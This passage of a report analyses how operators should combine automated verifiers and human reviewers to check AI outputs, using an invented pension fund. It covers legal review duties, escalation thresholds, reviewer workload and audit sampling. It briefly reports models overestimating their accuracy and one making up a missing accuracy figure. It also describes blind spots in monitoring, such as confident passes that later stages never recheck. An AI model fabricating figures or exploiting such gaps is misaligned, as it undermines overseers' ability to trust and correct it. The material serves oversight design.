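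Medical trials since then point the same way, with some exceptions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with others who had only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises this trial and later work. A later trial, in which information arrived in stages, found a modest improvement. Other studies suggest larger benefits where physicians receive training in AI or where the workflow is built around collaboration. The Pakistani trial showed that trained physicians can still follow a flawed recommendation.

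### What makes people check at work?

Experimenters tell participants to check something, but in ordinary work people have to decide for themselves when checking is worth the trouble. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people in 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*. They did the interviews between July and October 2023, so the findings reflect experiences with early versions of ChatGPT and similar tools.

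People usually checked a text when they expected to have to defend it to someone outside the firm. A sales and marketing lead said that even when an answer seemed quite correct, they still had to find reference points to back it up. The tool's references were often useless because the links led to missing pages. The same person concluded that the answer was "not wrong" but its source was "nonexistent".

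People also checked outputs when the information might be out of date. A partner in a Kenyan law firm refused to rely on ChatGPT for legal research because there was no guarantee that it included Parliament's latest changes to the law. A librarian at the firm checks with the official gazette and the government printers whether a law has changed. This is slower than asking a second model, but it uses information the first model did not have.

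Others compared tools. A financial consultant gave the same question to three of them and looked for agreement, although models often share mistakes.

Some people limit what they use AI for instead of checking its outputs. One participant would never let an AI system make a financial decision, though it could help with the analysis. A trainer in the power sector advised against using AI outside one's own field, because "you cannot review it, you cannot check." Another participant had done so, using AI to help write a proposal on a subject the firm had little experience with, and considered the result a success, despite being badly placed to judge it.

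These are self-reports, and the researchers did not measure how many errors the checks caught. The participants used AI tools at least three times a week, so the sample leaves out anyone who had tried them and given up. The interviewees checked carefully because their own name or their firm's was on the result. A reviewer who passes hundreds of answers a day and never hears about them again doesn't have that reason to be careful. The invented fund might get more careful work by telling reviewers when an answer they passed later led to a complaint.

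### Is human review more accurate but slower, costlier and more subjective?

This is roughly how Lu and colleagues described the trade-off in their taxonomy.

Greater accuracy is the least certain part of the claim. Suppose reviewers in the invented fund matched Zefr's, who missed 3% of violations and wrongly flagged about 2.4% of acceptable videos. If they read all 100,000 answers, they would catch 970 of the 1,000 violations and raise about 2,400 false alarms, so about 29% of their flags would be correct. But if they overlooked violations, which make up 1% of the answers, as often as the students overlooked rare cancer cells, they would catch fewer than half. A guard model with WildGuard's benchmark rates would catch 891 violations but raise about 13,000 false alarms. People seem to have a clearer advantage in avoiding false alarms than in finding rare violations.

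Human review costs more per item. At Zefr, reviewing a video cost about 65 cents, compared with 2 cents for the cheapest models. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much damage an undetected error does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which a reviewer needs 27 minutes to look up every figure in a financial brief, and an undetected error wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every brief saves time overall if more than 27 / 600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error. In the accompanying experiment, the reviewer was a model. It looked up more figures when told that errors were more common, but not in the way the theory predicts.

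At the invented fund, reading an answer takes one minute and 1% of answers break a requirement. If reviewers caught every violation, reading every answer would save time only if each uncaught violation created more than 100 minutes of work for the fund. If they caught half, the threshold would be 200 minutes.

It is also easy to underestimate the time people need when a model writes the first draft. Some of the Kenyan and Nigerian workers reported large savings, such as 30 or 40 minutes for work that used to take two hours. However, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may need longer to edit an AI-generated reply to a patient than to write their own. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. In New York, 75 health professionals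 used only 19.4% of the drafts that a system prepared for them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no answer, so it gave staff more to read even though it was meant to reduce their reading.

People apply different standards when they check outputs. One of the two evaluators of the 60 test cases flagged twice as many as the other. Models also disagree with one another, and some change their verdicts when someone rearranges the policy. People can notice that the policy doesn't cover a case and ask someone to decide, which a judge model usually can't do.

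## Which outputs should a person check?

The law requires a person to check some decisions, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. For most other outputs, whether a person should check depends on how likely an error is, how much damage it would do, and how much of that damage a reviewer would prevent.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, interprets this as a prohibition in principle on such decisions and links it to human dignity.

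The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision with the person's express consent, when a contract makes it necessary, or when EU or national law authorises it. The organisation must then protect the person's rights, for example by letting them ask for human intervention. It therefore needs staff who can reconsider contested decisions, but they don't have to review every decision in advance.

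Few of the invented pension assistant's answers are decisions in this sense. Explaining the rule on early retirement doesn't change a member's rights. But if the fund let the system reject applications for an ill-health pension, Article 22 would almost certainly apply.

An automated output may legally count as a decision even if a person is added at the end of the process. In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the credit scores that SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates automatically and supplies to banks. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that it was unclear whether the score alone could count as a decision, because the bank formally decides on the loan. The court ruled that it does if the bank "draws strongly" (as quoted by Michalsons) on the score to establish, implement or end a contract. A poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. According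 to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court also thought that treating the score only as preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in legal protection. It left a German court to decide whether a national exemption permits such scoring.

The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't directly settle what happens inside one organisation. Its reasoning could still apply to the invented fund. If staff rejected nearly every ill-health application that the system scored poorly, a court might well treat the score as the decision. UK law addresses this more directly in Article 22A, *Automated individual decision-making*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

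Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exemptions, for instance in some police and border work.

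These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The high-risk list includes systems that decide on behalf of an authority who is eligible for essential public benefits, but an assistant that only explains pensions is probably not high-risk.

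### Does a person have to answer for the decision?

Some people would require a human check even where the law does not. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that automated checking can at best establish that an output is correct. They add that in high-stakes fields, someone who understands the output must also accept responsibility for its use, even if AI systems could check themselves perfectly. A pension scheme member who loses part of her pension through a wrong decision can question a named official, demand reasons and appeal, none of which she can do with an automated checker's 0.97 probability that the decision is correct.

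The argument is convincing only if the official can judge the case. Suppose a reviewer in the invented fund has to approve one answer a minute and misses two violations in a day. She signed off on both answers, but had no time to open the rulebook. Her signature gives the member someone to blame but does little to prevent the error, and the manager who set the pace is not held responsible.

People should still be responsible for decisions, but a reviewer's signature is a meaningful check only if the reviewer has the time, evidence and authority to refuse to sign. The fund could hold reviewers responsible for the cases they had time to examine, and a named manager responsible for the verifier's thresholds and the reviewers' workload.

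Liu and colleagues also respond to the objection that human approval would slow everything down. They propose recording what an expert has validated, along with the evidence, the limits of its validity and the expert's name, so that others can reuse it. In the invented fund, a pension specialist could carefully check and approve the explanation of the 25% lump-sum limit once, and the assistant could then give it to thousands of members without a hurried check each time. The proposal is untested, though, and someone would have to withdraw the explanation when the rule changed.

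### When a review is worth its cost

For outputs that don't need a person on principle, the decision comes down to a comparison of costs. Let p be the chance of an error without a review, p′ the chance after one, L the loss from an error and h the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p′L + h. Review therefore pays when

(p − p′) × L > h

The table applies the rule to four kinds of answer from the invented fund. All the figures are invented, including the cost of a reviewer's time, €30 an hour.

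| Answer | p | p′ | L | Loss prevented, (p − p′) × L | h | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office opening hours | 0.5% | 0.1% | €5 | €0.02 | €0.50 | No |
| Earliest retirement age | 0.5% | 0.1% | €500 | €2 | €1 | Yes |
| Pension rights after a divorce | 50% | 20% | €2,000 | €600 | €15 | Yes |
| Another member's data, reviewer can't see the login | 0.01% | 0.01% | €50,000 | €0 | €0.50 | No |

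Disclosing data would be the most serious error, but a reviewer who can't see the login can't prevent it, so the fund has to leave this check to code.

The rule also applies after a verifier has checked an answer, with p as the chance that the automatic action is wrong. In the invented example, the verifier passes 97,120 answers a day, and 100 of them (about 0.1%) break a requirement. If a reviewer catches half of these and each review costs €0.50, reviewing passed answers saves money only if an error costs more than about €970.

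If the guardrail automatically blocks flagged answers, about 69% of those blocks are mistakes. If a reviewer would misjudge only 5% of flagged answers, having one read them saves money when a needless refusal costs more than about €0.80, provided that the reviewer seldom releases a real violation. The fund should therefore spend most of its reviewers' time on flagged answers, and have them read passed answers in full only where an error would be very expensive.

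In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a simpler version of the rule for a reviewer who is always right (p′ = 0). The system should escalate whenever its chance of being correct falls below 1 − h/L. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. Escalation is less worthwhile when the reviewer is less reliable. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the threshold falls to 50%.

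The loss L is usually the hardest figure to estimate, and an operator may count only its own losses. A wrong retirement date might lose the member a year's income, while the invented fund only has to handle a phone call. If the fund leaves her loss out of L, the rule will lead to too few reviews.

### Escalation by confidence

The cost rule needs a value of p for each output. A well-calibrated verifier supplies one directly. With a poorly calibrated verifier, an operator can still sort outputs by confidence and find a suitable threshold by experiment:

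1. Reviewers label a sample of outputs without seeing the verifier's verdicts.
2. The operator tries different thresholds on the sample and chooses the one with the lowest total cost, or the one that keeps errors below a limit with the fewest reviews.
3. The operator applies that threshold, unchanged, to a second labelled sample and counts the errors and escalations.

The second sample is necessary because the chosen threshold partly reflects chance. If the first sample happens to contain no errors with scores between 0.80 and 0.85, a threshold of 0.80 will look safer than it is.

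For escalation to work, the verifier must also be less confident when it is wrong. Hu measured this by sending people the half of the items with the least certain verdicts and calculating the error rate on the rest. The last column follows from the published error rates.

| Model | Error rate, all items | Error rate, more certain half | Share of errors in the half sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
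| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

Choosing half of the items at random would send people about 50% of the errors, so OLMo's confidence is only slightly better than chance at locating its mistakes. Temperature scaling can't improve this because it keeps the scores in the same order. Hu compared three signals and found that the probability of the verdict word ranked errors best. The model's written confidence rating was still useful, and agreement among repeated answers was weaker.

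The error rates in the table also leave out the reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewers got 10% of their half wrong, the combined error rate with Gemma would be 9.2%. Few operators could afford to have people read half of all outputs. Hu's result at 50% doesn't show how well the same models would do if people read only 2%.

### Learning when to escalate

An operator can train a second model to predict when the verifier is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this with moderation decisions by nine language models. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, the company whose reviewers assessed the 1,500 videos described earlier. Their predictor is a simple statistical model that combines the probabilities of the possible verdicts, the language model's reported confidence, and whether it declined to decide.

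The language model can decline because the evidence is insufficient or because the policy doesn't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues would send the first kind of case to a senior reviewer and use the second to improve the policy.

The threshold was chosen on one part of the data and tested on another. On about 900 of GPT-4o-mini's decisions about text, the predictor escalated 148. The best simple method, which uses the gap between the two most likely verdicts, escalated 331. The published scores imply that the predictor caught 105 of the 150 mistakes and the simple method caught 117. With the predictor, reviewers would therefore have less than half as much to read and would catch only 12 fewer mistakes.

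The reported savings are less reliable. Bachar and colleagues calculate that the predictor cut the expected cost from $132 to $38. But their formula adds the cost of every missed mistake and also subtracts that cost for every mistake a reviewer catches, so it counts each catch twice. Counting each catch once, with their stated ratio of review cost to error cost, gives about $118 for the predictor and $207 for the simple method, compared with $127 for trusting the model every time.

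The cost rule explains why the gain is so small. A review in this example costs 64% as much as an error, so reviewing escalated decisions lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of them are wrong. About 71% of the decisions the predictor escalated were wrong, compared with only 35% for the simple method, whose escalations therefore cost more than they saved.

Results on the videos were mixed. Escalating fewer outputs is an improvement only if few mistakes are missed, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite many were. Escalations fell from 90 to 20, but judging by the scores, those 20 included only about 8 of the 45 mistakes, while the simple method caught well over half.

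### Can a model decide for itself when to ask?

An operator could also let the model choose between acting and handing the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction and then decided whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for similar cases.

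The models differed widely in how readily they escalated cases. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so readily that its estimated threshold, the stated accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases, was above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Most models also overestimated their own accuracy, with overestimates in 66% of the combinations of model and case type.

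DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, then counted how often the models made the better choice given that ratio. Telling them this helped mainly when they also reasoned before deciding.

| Model | No cost stated | Cost stated | Cost stated, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 87.1% |

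After further training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of task that the training had left out. But when the prompt no longer supplied the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The arithmetic takes one line of code, so the hypothetical fund should take a calibrated score from the verifier and let a program apply the threshold. The fund can then change the threshold without having to test how the model responds to a new instruction.

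### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that just meets an error limit on one sample will often fail to meet it on the next. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a safety margin based on the size of the sample. The method starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts the errors among the labelled items that score above it. It then calculates the highest true error rate plausible given that count. If this rate is within the limit, the method lowers the threshold a little and repeats the test. When a threshold fails, the method stops and uses the last one that passed.

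The calculation is simplest when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is R, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − R)ⁿ. With 230 items and a true rate of 1%, this chance is just under 10%. The invented fund would therefore need to check about 230 answers above a threshold, and find no errors, to be 90% confident that the error rate there is below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need to check about 2,300.

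Jung and colleagues tested the method on judge models that chose the better of two summaries. The target was 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time using a different random set of 500 labelled items to choose the thresholds.

| Method | Runs that met the target | Items judged automatically |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, accept any confidence of at least 0.9 | 42.0% | 89.6% |
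| GPT-4-turbo, threshold that just meets the target on the sample | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Three models in sequence, threshold with a safety margin | 90.8% | 55.7% |

The safety margin nearly doubled the share of successful runs, and the models still judged almost as many items. A better measure of confidence was partly responsible. To get this measure, Jung and colleagues showed each judge examples of individual annotators' choices, had it imitate several annotators in turn, and averaged the results. On one collection, this cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

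These are old models, and choosing the better summary is easier to get wrong than many flag-or-pass decisions. The guarantee also holds only while new items resemble the labelled ones, so a new rulebook or a new assistant would invalidate the fund's threshold. It covers the average error rate across all accepted answers, so the rate on questions about divorce could still be high. And if the people who labelled the sample misread a rule, answers that repeat their mistake count as correct.

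### How much is left for people to read?

Review burden is the share of outputs that a person must still inspect to keep the remaining errors below a set limit. If reviewers in the hypothetical fund read only the 2,880 flagged answers and judged every one correctly, the burden would be 2.9% with an error limit of 0.1%.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured the burden of checking for the kind of document work that financial firms do, such as extracting terms from a fund's documents, screening names against a list and reconciling balances. The study tested six tasks with four models in three set-ups, and ran each of the 72 configurations three times. In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each item, and decline to answer if the document gave no answer. The third added a step in which the model checked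 its own work against the source.

Of the 72 configurations, 57 produced a fully correct result in a single demonstration, but only 32 met a stricter standard for accuracy, consistency, real citations and informative confidence. Ahuja then calculated how much a person would have to check to keep errors below 1% of items. He set the confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

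| Set-up | Accuracy | Review burden | Error limit broken | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 0 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 3 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 4 of 20 | 22.1 s |

Self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and reduced the burden by only five percentage points compared with citations and confidence alone. It brought no detectable gain in accuracy. Ahuja's results include three failures out of 20 without self-checking and four with it. That difference is too small to blame on self-checking, although he writes that it was the only set-up to break the error limit.

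The 44% is also doubtful because it is below 47%, which Ahuja describes as the minimum possible burden for self-checking. Ahuja calculated this minimum by choosing each threshold with knowledge of the actual errors. The measured burden can be lower only because some thresholds let too many errors through, so part of the apparent saving comes from checking too little.

Reviewers could also skip some outputs in the plain set-up. Ahuja puts its review rate at 100%, reasoning that without stated confidence a reviewer has no basis for choosing what to skip, but the outputs could be ranked by a separate verifier or by question type. Every model was completely accurate at extracting fixed fields, so a labelled sample would have justified skipping most of those reviews even without confidence scores.

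For the invented fund, the most relevant task is summarising a long document with citations. On that task, the models' stated confidence hardly distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones, scoring 0.52 where 0.5 is chance. If the fund relied on its assistant's own confidence, it could need far more review than the 49% average.

Ahuja worked alone, with a modest sample and standards that reflect one practitioner's view. Four of the six tasks used artificial documents, which are tidier than real ones. He also found and corrected an error in one of his answer keys that had led to two models being marked down for correct answers. None of his automatic checks had detected it. The study is useful mainly because it measures a quantity that most evaluations ignore, and its exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

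### Cheap verifiers first

To reduce both computing costs and human work, an operator can arrange verifiers in a chain. A cheap one decides the easy cases and sends the rest to a more expensive one, and people receive what remains. In the invented fund, the numbers might look like this:

| Stage | Answers received | Decided | Sent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard model | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
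| Large judge model with the evidence | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Human reviewer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

At one minute each, the last 1,000 answers would take about 17 hours to check, or just over a day's work for two reviewers. Jung and colleagues' chain of models worked the same way. Its two cheaper models made 56% of the automatic judgements, and GPT-4-turbo made the rest.

A chain of two verifiers saves money if the first is cheap enough and decides enough cases. If the first costs c₁ per output, the second costs c₂, and a share e of outputs goes on to the second, the chain costs an average of c₁ + e × c₂ per output. Using the second verifier for every output costs c₂ per output. If c₁ is 0.1 cents, c₂ is 2 cents and e is 5%, the chain costs 0.2 cents per output, a tenth of what the second verifier alone would cost.

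The same formula applies to time, but using two stages didn't save any in *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026). The guardrail checks users' questions with a conventional classifier on an ordinary processor, and sends uncertain ones to a small language model on a specialised chip. The classifier decided 123 of 130 live questions, but it took about 39 milliseconds per question, while the language model took only 22. The two stages together averaged 41.6 milliseconds, almost twice as long as sending every question straight to the language model. The design might still be worthwhile if the specialised chips are scarce.

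Errors at the first stage are also final if the verifier is confident, because later stages don't check those answers. If the fund's guard model confidently passes 80 of the day's 1,000 violations, the chain can catch at most 92% of violations, however good the judge model and the reviewers are. The first stage therefore needs a strict threshold for passing an answer. Answers where a miss would be very serious should skip it and go straight to the stronger verifier.

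### When reviewers can't keep up

Published methods often escalate far more outputs to human reviewers than a large service could handle. The next table applies their escalation rates to the invented fund's 100,000 daily answers, assuming each reviewer reads 480 a day.

| Source | Share left for people | Reviewers the fund would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hu, least certain half | 50% | 104 |
| Ahuja, citations and confidence | 49% | 102 |
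| Jung and colleagues, three models | 44% | 92 |
| Bachar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini on text | 16% | 33 |

The fund's assistant makes fewer errors than most of the models in these studies, so fewer of its answers should need review. Still, an operator should work out how many reviewers it needs before choosing a threshold. If the fund employs six reviewers, they can read 2,880 answers a day, which is exactly how many its verifier flags on an average day. If a new pension law raises that number to 3,200, the backlog grows by 320 answers a day and exceeds a full day's work after ten working days.

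Delays become serious before the team reaches its limit. For one reviewer who takes a minute on average, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait in minutes is u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time she is busy. Members wait an average of 4 minutes when she is busy 80% of the time, 19 minutes at 95%, and 99 minutes at 99%. A team that shares one queue does better, but its waiting times also rise steeply near full capacity.

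Asking people to work faster is a poor solution. A reviewer with 20 seconds per answer will probably accept more of the verifier's verdicts without checking. In the cost rule, this lowers h but raises p′ towards p, so the review may no longer be worth even its lower cost.

It is better to decide in advance which reviews to drop. With a fixed number of hours, the fund prevents the most loss by ranking cases by the loss prevented per minute of review and working down the list. This is (p − p′) × L divided by the minutes the review takes. In the earlier example, reviewing the answer to a divorce question takes 30 minutes and prevents €20 of loss per minute, while reviewing an answer on the earliest retirement age takes two minutes and prevents €1 per minute. The divorce question should come first, even though the reviewer could check fifteen retirement-age answers in the same time.

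Cases that the law requires a person to decide should stay outside this ranking and have their own reserved reviewer hours. Otherwise, in a busy week, some of them could end up being decided automatically without anyone having chosen that.

The fund also needs a default for answers that nobody checks in time. It could release an unchecked answer about office hours with little risk. For a question about divorce, it should tell the member that a specialist will reply within a few days. A retirement application should wait until someone has checked it.

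## How can an operator tell whether a verifier still works?

Suppose the invented fund's verifier flags 2,880 answers a day in January and 2,000 a day in June. The assistant may have improved, or the verifier may be missing more violations. Every missed violation is among the answers that passed, so someone has to read some of those, as well as the flagged answers, to tell which happened.

Complaints don't reliably show what a verifier misses. Pinterest measures every day what share of the views on its platform goes to content that breaks a policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many people never report harmful content, and some seek it out. Likewise, the fund's members can't report a wrong retirement date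 they haven't noticed.

### Auditing flags and passes separately

A random sample of 1,000 answers from the invented fund would contain about ten violations, of which the verifier would have missed one. That is too few cases to estimate a miss rate. An operator can sample more efficiently by drawing flagged and passed answers separately and scaling up each result to the size of its group.

| | Answers that day | Audited | Violations found | Estimated violations |
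|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 2,880 | 300 | 94 | 902 |
| **Passed** | 97,120 | 2,000 | 2 | 97 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | 2,300 | 96 | 999 |

The estimated miss rate is 97 / 999, or 9.7%. Without the scaling, it would be 2 / 96, or 2.1%, because the audit covered a much larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones. The estimated prevalence is 1.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,300 answers would have a margin of about 0.4 points. The miss rate is much less certain because it depends on only two missed violations, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%.

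If the chance of an audit varies from answer to answer, each violation found is given a weight of 1/r, where r is the probability that the audit would select that answer. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a Pinterest model that either passes an item or escalates it to a reviewer. The model passed 42% of items, compared with 20% for its predecessor, yet the weighted audit estimated its miss rate at 13.2%, slightly below the predecessor's. A violation found at an audit probability of 1 in 1,000 counts as 1,000 violations, so a single find can distort the estimate. *PinSieve* therefore caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but tends to understate the misses.

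An operator can also group the outputs that the verifier passed by score and sample more heavily where misses are likely. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this in a simulation, with a classifier that finds the few paragraphs about wages in a central bank's records of talks with firms. Simple random sampling gave recall estimates with a spread of 0.034, and sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread to 0.014.

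Sampling equal numbers from each confidence band can also make an estimate worse. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) used 200 human labels to estimate how often GPT-5.5 answered test questions correctly. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers from each band and 2.5 with numbers proportional to band size. Simple random sampling would have given about 2.8. This result differs from the central bank's because the bank was looking for a rare class, while Choi and colleagues wanted an overall average. The invented fund is looking for rare misses, so it should sample extra passes from just below the threshold. But every pass needs some chance of selection, or the audit can never find violations that the verifier passes with confidence.

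Reviewers should read the sampled flags and passes in one mixed pile, without seeing the verifier's verdicts. Violations would make up about 4% of the fund's mixed pile, compared with 0.1% of the passes alone, so reviewers should also be less likely to overlook them.

### What a clean sample proves

If an audit of n randomly chosen passes finds no violations, the true violation rate among passes is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" works because the chance of a clean sample, (1 − R)ⁿ, falls to 5% when the true rate R is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read that an operation had no complications, as long as more than 30 patients had the operation.

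The fund would need 3,000 clean passes to claim that fewer than 0.1% of its passed answers break a requirement. Reading them would take 50 hours, and the claim would still allow up to 97 missed violations a day. The fund would also be unlikely to get a clean sample. At its true rate of about 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 is clean only about 5% of the time, and even at half that rate, only 22% of the time. A single violation in the sample would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

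The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before concluding anything from zero events. If reviewers overlook half of the violations they read, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also applies only to the group the audit sampled. If 1% of the fund's answers concern divorce, 3,000 randomly sampled passes include about 30 of them, and finding no violations shows only that the violation rate for divorce questions is below roughly 10%.

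### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

Reading thousands of answers is expensive, so it is tempting to calculate prevalence from the verifier's own flags. The calculation uses two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is another name for recall, or 1 minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that the verifier passes, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. If v is the prevalence, the share of outputs that the verifier flags is

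q = v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for v gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

v = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The fund's hypothetical verifier, which has WildGuard's error rates, flags 13.86% of answers. With a sensitivity of 0.891 and a specificity of 0.869, the formula returns 0.0076 / 0.76, or 1%, which is correct. But if the fund believes the specificity is 0.859, one percentage point too low, the formula returns −0.3%, which is impossible. Such a small error matters because nearly all of the flags are false alarms, and the formula estimates the violation rate from the few that remain.

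A negative result is at least an obvious warning. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1, which is reasonable in a report that shows the whole interval. But a dashboard that replaced a single negative figure with 0 would hide the warning and show the fund no violations.

The main contribution of Lee and colleagues is an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates themselves. It is based on this approximate variance, in which n is the number of outputs the verifier judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and violating outputs that people labelled:

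variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − v)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + v² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Running the verifier on more outputs shrinks only the first term. When violations are rare, the second term dominates, so most of the labels should go to acceptable outputs. If the fund labels 4,400 acceptable answers to measure specificity, the range for the corrected prevalence still runs from below zero to 2.3%. If it instead labels 4,400 random answers and counts the violations, the range is about 0.7% to 1.3%.

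Choi and colleagues compared these two uses of human labels for 56 pairings of a model and a judge. Correcting the judge's verdicts needed fewer labels than a plain random audit in only six pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as a random audit that ignored them. The comparison even favours the judges, because it assumes their verdicts are free and unlimited.

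For the invented fund, Choi and colleagues' formula implies that the correction would need about 20 times as many labels as a random audit if the verifier had WildGuard's error rates. With the fund's usual verifier, which has a 2% false-alarm rate, it would need 2.6 times as many. If that rate fell to 0.1%, the correction would need only about a seventh as many labels as a random audit. The correction is therefore worth using when the false-alarm rate is far below the prevalence. Otherwise, the verifier is more useful for choosing which answers people should read.

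At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues design their judge's prompt mainly to reduce false alarms, because if prevalence were 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half of the detections false. They normally report the measured prevalence without correcting it for the judge's errors. They apply the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change they need to detect.

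### Borrowed error rates

The correction also assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same on the labelled sample as on everything else. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The judge made three errors on the 94 labelled pairs used to measure its specificity, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. None of those pairs compared two human reviewers, but the paper applies the same error rates to such pairs, calling this a plausible but untested assumption.

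*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when the assumption fails. Two models answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged the answers. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. In one such comparison, using one model's error rates for both made the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. If the invented fund replaced its assistant in March and kept the verifier's old error rates, it could make the same mistake.

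Other methods avoid dividing by that small number. One that Fiedler tested, PPI++, starts from the prevalence in the labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the verifier's flag rate there differs from its flag rate overall:

estimate = labelled prevalence + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the labelled sample)

The method computes λ from the data. For a poor verifier, λ is close to 0, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, the method stayed reliable as judge quality fell, but it needs new labels for each model.

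*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) instead uses labels to convert the judge's scores into probabilities, which takes fewer labels than the 1978 correction. However, when the share of correct answers differed between the labelled sample and the test, its estimates were off by up to 14 percentage points, while the 1978 correction was off by less than one. This is a serious drawback for monitoring a live service, where that share may change.

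### When the reference labels are wrong

An audit measures how often the verifier agrees with the labels. If a verifier is right on a share A of outputs, the labels are right on a share B, and their errors are independent, then they agree on

A × B + (1 − A) × (1 − B)

A verifier that is 98% accurate appears to be 93.2% accurate when scored against labels that are 95% accurate, if their errors are independent. Most of the apparent errors are errors in the labels. If the verifier has the same errors as the labels, its score can be too high instead.

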